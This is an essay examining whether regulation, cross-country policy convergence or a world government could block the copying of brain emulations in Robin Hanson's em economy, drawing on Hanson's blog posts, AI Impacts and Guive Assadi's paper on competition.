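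He traced the demand to three future changes. Longer lives mean more generations overlap, so the oldest and youngest people alive differ more in their values. Faster economic and social change makes values shift faster. Values may also become easier to alter, through stronger advertising and schooling or by rewiring brains directly, though he was less sure of this. The old would then disapprove of the young more than they do now and have a smaller share of influence over the world.

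Some futurists concluded that a superintelligent computer should take over and stop values from changing. Hanson compared them to the advocates of totalitarianism a century earlier, and he doubted that later generations would be as alien as these futurists feared. But he accepted that many people would be "disturbed enough to seek regulation to prevent value change". He thought the world could not yet coordinate well enough to control values usefully, and that the benefits might not outweigh the drawbacks.

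The post isn't about ems, but ems would have all three features to an extreme degree. An em running a thousand times faster than a human lives through a century in about five weeks. Its employer can tweak its mind. Copying also changes a population's values without altering anyone's mind, because employers can make more copies of whichever em has the attitudes they like. Anyone worried about drifting values therefore has a reason to restrict copying in particular. Hanson's doubts about coordination apply less well to a cap on copies, which requires only counting them, than to controlling values, which requires inspecting minds.

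Voters may also judge ems by a harsher standard than they apply to people. In *Hanson on Regulatory Bias*, from 2011, Caplan quotes Hanson's list of things that regulators hold to higher standards even when the consequences seem similar. On this list, new practices face higher standards than old ones, machine control higher standards than human control, and firms higher standards than individuals. All these biases would count against a company that runs copied minds for profit.

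### The price of stopping change

In 2021 Hanson attacked the "long reflection", a much more ambitious proposal to hold back change, suggested by philosophers including Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first make its own extinction unlikely, then put off irreversible steps such as settling space until it had worked out what is valuable. Their suggestions for how long this might take ranged from centuries to a million years.

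In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson objected that many small, ordinary choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes a society could undo only with enormous effort. An authority that wanted to prevent all such changes for centuries would have to interfere far more than one that only guarded against nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. Coordination on that scale, he wrote, "really would deserve the name 'world government'". Ord had guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe from catastrophe, but Hanson thought the reflection itself would need much more.

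This is an argument that the losses would be too great, but governments have often accepted terrible losses, above all in war. They might find these easy to accept, because much of the loss from a copying ban falls on copies that are never made, which can't vote or complain.

Hanson then argues that people living under such a regime would get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the change, and the regime might last forever. He means this as a warning, but it also helps his critics, because it is a reason to expect that a worldwide copying ban would be hard to repeal.

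He also concedes that societies might manage to hold back change "in a few limited areas for limited times". Em copying is one such area. A ban on it would not restrict most of life, so it would be much less demanding than the long reflection, though probably more demanding than a treaty on a single weapon.

### Why countries copy one another's rules

Hanson himself has raised the most serious difficulty for the defection reply. In 2020 he wrote about *Where Is My Flying Car?*, in which J. Storrs Hall blames changing American attitudes, and the regulation that followed, for holding back nuclear power and planes. In *The World Forager Elite*, posted on Overcoming Bias that September, Hanson asked how rules in one country could stop a technology when dozens of other countries were free to adopt it. If nations compete, one nation's restraint should make the others more eager to adopt the technology.

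Nuclear power may be a special case, because its technology is close to that of nuclear weapons and the major powers may have put pressure on other countries. Few countries can build at the necessary scale. But Hanson found the same pattern elsewhere. Almost every country copied the American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum and kept to it for decades, although he thinks the earlier system of property rights was better. China kept to the consensus against human cloning, though many people had expected otherwise. In the Covid-19 pandemic, most governments adopted lockdowns and masks at about the same time. When Hanson wrote, no government had allowed a Covid challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

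He attributes this to elites around the world, who talk until they agree. Regulators follow them because a regulator who deviates takes far more of the blame if something goes wrong. He compares the process to a band of foragers reaching a decision through gossip. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, written soon afterwards, he calls these elites a "close substitute" for a world government. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he finds informal convergence in fields including medicine, finance, schools, aviation, telecoms and the media.

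The defection reply requires only one country to permit em copying, which is plausible if countries decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 countries has a 5% chance of permitting it. If they all decide separately, the chance that every country forbids it is about 1 in 29,000. If they fall into ten groups whose members all decide alike, the chance is 60%, and if they all follow a single consensus, it is 95%. Each country's own chance of permitting copying is the same in all three cases, so the reply depends heavily on an independence that Hanson says governments lack.

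Ems would not escape the elites' attention either. Hanson thinks elites leave many topics to others but overrule the experts once a choice stirs moral feelings, and copying human minds for sale would surely stir them.

Hanson could answer that his examples involve modest advantages. A country that gained 0.1 percentage points of growth a year by permitting a forbidden technology would take about 700 years to double in size relative to its rivals, so its regulators lose little by conforming. A country whose em economy doubled every month would double relative to its rivals in about a month. I find this answer persuasive only for the period after growth has begun.

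 Before then, a government has only a forecast to set against the certain disapproval of its peers.

When the stakes are high, countries sometimes loosen rules that others keep. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that Russia and China relaxed some rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before the West did. Those vaccines were less effective, which AI Impacts attributes to the best medical research being in the West. Likewise, a country willing to permit ems may be unable to build them. Britain approved a small Covid challenge trial in February 2021, but several vaccines were already in use by then. AI Impacts also judges that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, so a ban would be easiest to maintain before anyone had a working em.

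Convergence between countries' policies could also help Hanson's argument. He observes that policy now varies far more over time than between places, since elites change their minds and authorities everywhere then follow. A worldwide ban could therefore end almost everywhere at once, without one country defecting first. He also cites the economist John Nye's point that the few nations able to pursue a new technology set the first standards, which later regulators are reluctant to defy. If the first country with ems let them multiply, others might copy its rules. But an early leader can also turn restrictive, as Hanson thinks the United States did with planes.

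Hanson expects forager values to decline in an age of em and better-trained elites, "such as ems", to regulate more sensibly. Both changes require ems to be influential already, so neither can explain how the first ems get permission to multiply.

### How bans end

In *Why Excess Regulation?* (8 June 2026), Hanson offers an explanation of why competition hasn't removed bad rules. He compares systems by how fast they can find and adopt better alternatives. He argues that capitalism does this quickly and governments slowly, yet governments steer capitalism far more than the reverse.

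Hanson traces excess regulation to war, which rewarded large-scale coordination and so favoured empires that could tax and draft from smaller communities while resisting interference from them. Societies also did better with courts that the parties to a dispute couldn't easily sway. Later, empires won more support for their wars by merging local cultures into national ones, and people who felt part of one national community became more eager to regulate each other's behaviour. He sees excess regulation as a side effect of powers that governments acquired for other reasons, and thinks most specific regulations are maladaptive compared with the private arrangements that would replace them.

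If he is right, a rule can last a long time even if it makes a country poorer. That weakens his 2016 answer to Caplan, which relied on somebody removing the obstacles. But his account also implies that governments shaped by war should care about military strength, so a state might permit ems as soldiers or weapons designers even if it would not permit them merely as cheap labour. It might also keep them under its own control, which would differ from the lightly regulated market in the book.

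In another post, *This Time Is Always Different*, from around mid-2026, Hanson writes that opponents of big changes have often managed to block them, at least in some large region for a time, and that this has on average gone badly for those regions. He takes this record as a reason not to block changes, but it also suggests that some regions will block future changes despite the harm to themselves.

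The post is about proposals for a worldwide pause in AI development, but one of its arguments draws on the history of technology in general. Hanson says that nobody has seen a committee wait until a change seemed good and then allow it. Such bodies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", and where a block did end, outside forces ended it. He also calls the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge". The history he describes gives little reason to expect regulators to lift a copying restriction once they felt reassured. Ending it would take outside pressure, and a worldwide ban would leave nobody outside it to apply that pressure. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly wrote that a global pause would leave no outside adopter to show what is lost by waiting.

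Another reader asked which changes anyone had blocked indefinitely. An anonymous commenter called nuclear energy "the classic example". Someone responded that the United States has 94 operating reactors, China 63 and France 57, but had taken these figures from an AI search tool without checking them. The next reply was that nuclear power's potential had been vastly larger.

"Blocked" here means held far below potential, and a cap on em copies would have to do the same to ems. Ems would be harder to limit than reactors. A country that builds a tenth of the reactors it could gets a tenth of the power, but a country that starts with a tenth of the ems it could have and lets them double every month is only about three months behind.

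Another comment shows a weakness in Hanson's use of history. If opponents who are right usually win, the harmful changes never happen, and the changes that do happen look better than the average proposal. The same selection affects his reply to Caplan that farming and industry arrived despite obstacles, because any growth spurt that obstacles prevented would be missing from the list.

### Competition or collective choice

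Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI asks whether competition might push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. His paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, from about 2023, cites *The Age of Em* and uses the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen that outcome for humanity.

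Assadi sees three things that could prevent a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can safely ignore its competitors. Assuming that competition prevails if all three are absent, he derives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

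He gives no probabilities, but if each factor were 70%, the bound would be about 34%. The third factor matters less for ems, because a strong defence would let a country safely keep its own ban on copying but wouldn't stop other countries from permitting it. Using only the first two factors, at 70% each, the chance that neither a world government nor strong coordination exists to stop copying everywhere is 49%.

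Assadi accepts much of the evidence for convergence. He points to similar rules on human cloning in very different countries, and cites Hanson's idea that a merged global elite might gradually become a world government. But he suspects that competition is only temporarily weak. Most people now live far above subsistence, so societies can survive with disadvantageous practices. Technology also changes too fast for competition to eliminate the institutions poorly suited to it. If income per person stopped growing or technology became stable, competition could strengthen again.

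An em economy would meet the first of these conditions, since its workers earn little more than subsistence. But it would do so only after copying had begun, so Assadi's argument gives more reason to expect that competition would govern an em world once it exists than that competition would bring it about.

His discussion of treaties shows how hard it would be to bind a government that wanted to create one. He describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining environmental agreements deposit large sums, which they would lose if they cheated. This might work well for most treaties, but a country that expected its output to double every month could forfeit a deposit worth a year's output and recover the loss within a few months. The deposit would deter only governments that doubted Hanson's growth forecast or expected other states to use force.

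Assadi also considers what happens when one country pulls ahead. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration, he suggests, might take a country from 15% to about 95%, enough to conquer the world. A country that successfully defected when there was no world government could thus become one, and without rivals it could itself restrict copying. Competition among jurisdictions might therefore explain how an em economy starts, but it doesn't guarantee that the economy stays free of such restrictions.

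Hanson shares some of this expectation. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that a world government "seems pretty likely eventually", partly because humans are so eager to decide their future collectively. He thinks one built on present forms of government would be incompetent, meet strong resistance and probably not last long. He worries more about futarchy, his own proposed system, in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself might be "quite effective at preventing the rise of rivals".

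He develops the thought in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, where he suggests that weak government may be a big reason the past had so much competition. He thinks there is too much government today, but he expects that better methods of governing would lead to more government. A government able to suppress its rivals could also suppress a defecting em city, so Hanson's forecast is more likely to hold if ems arrive before such a government does. He doesn't estimate in either post which will come first.
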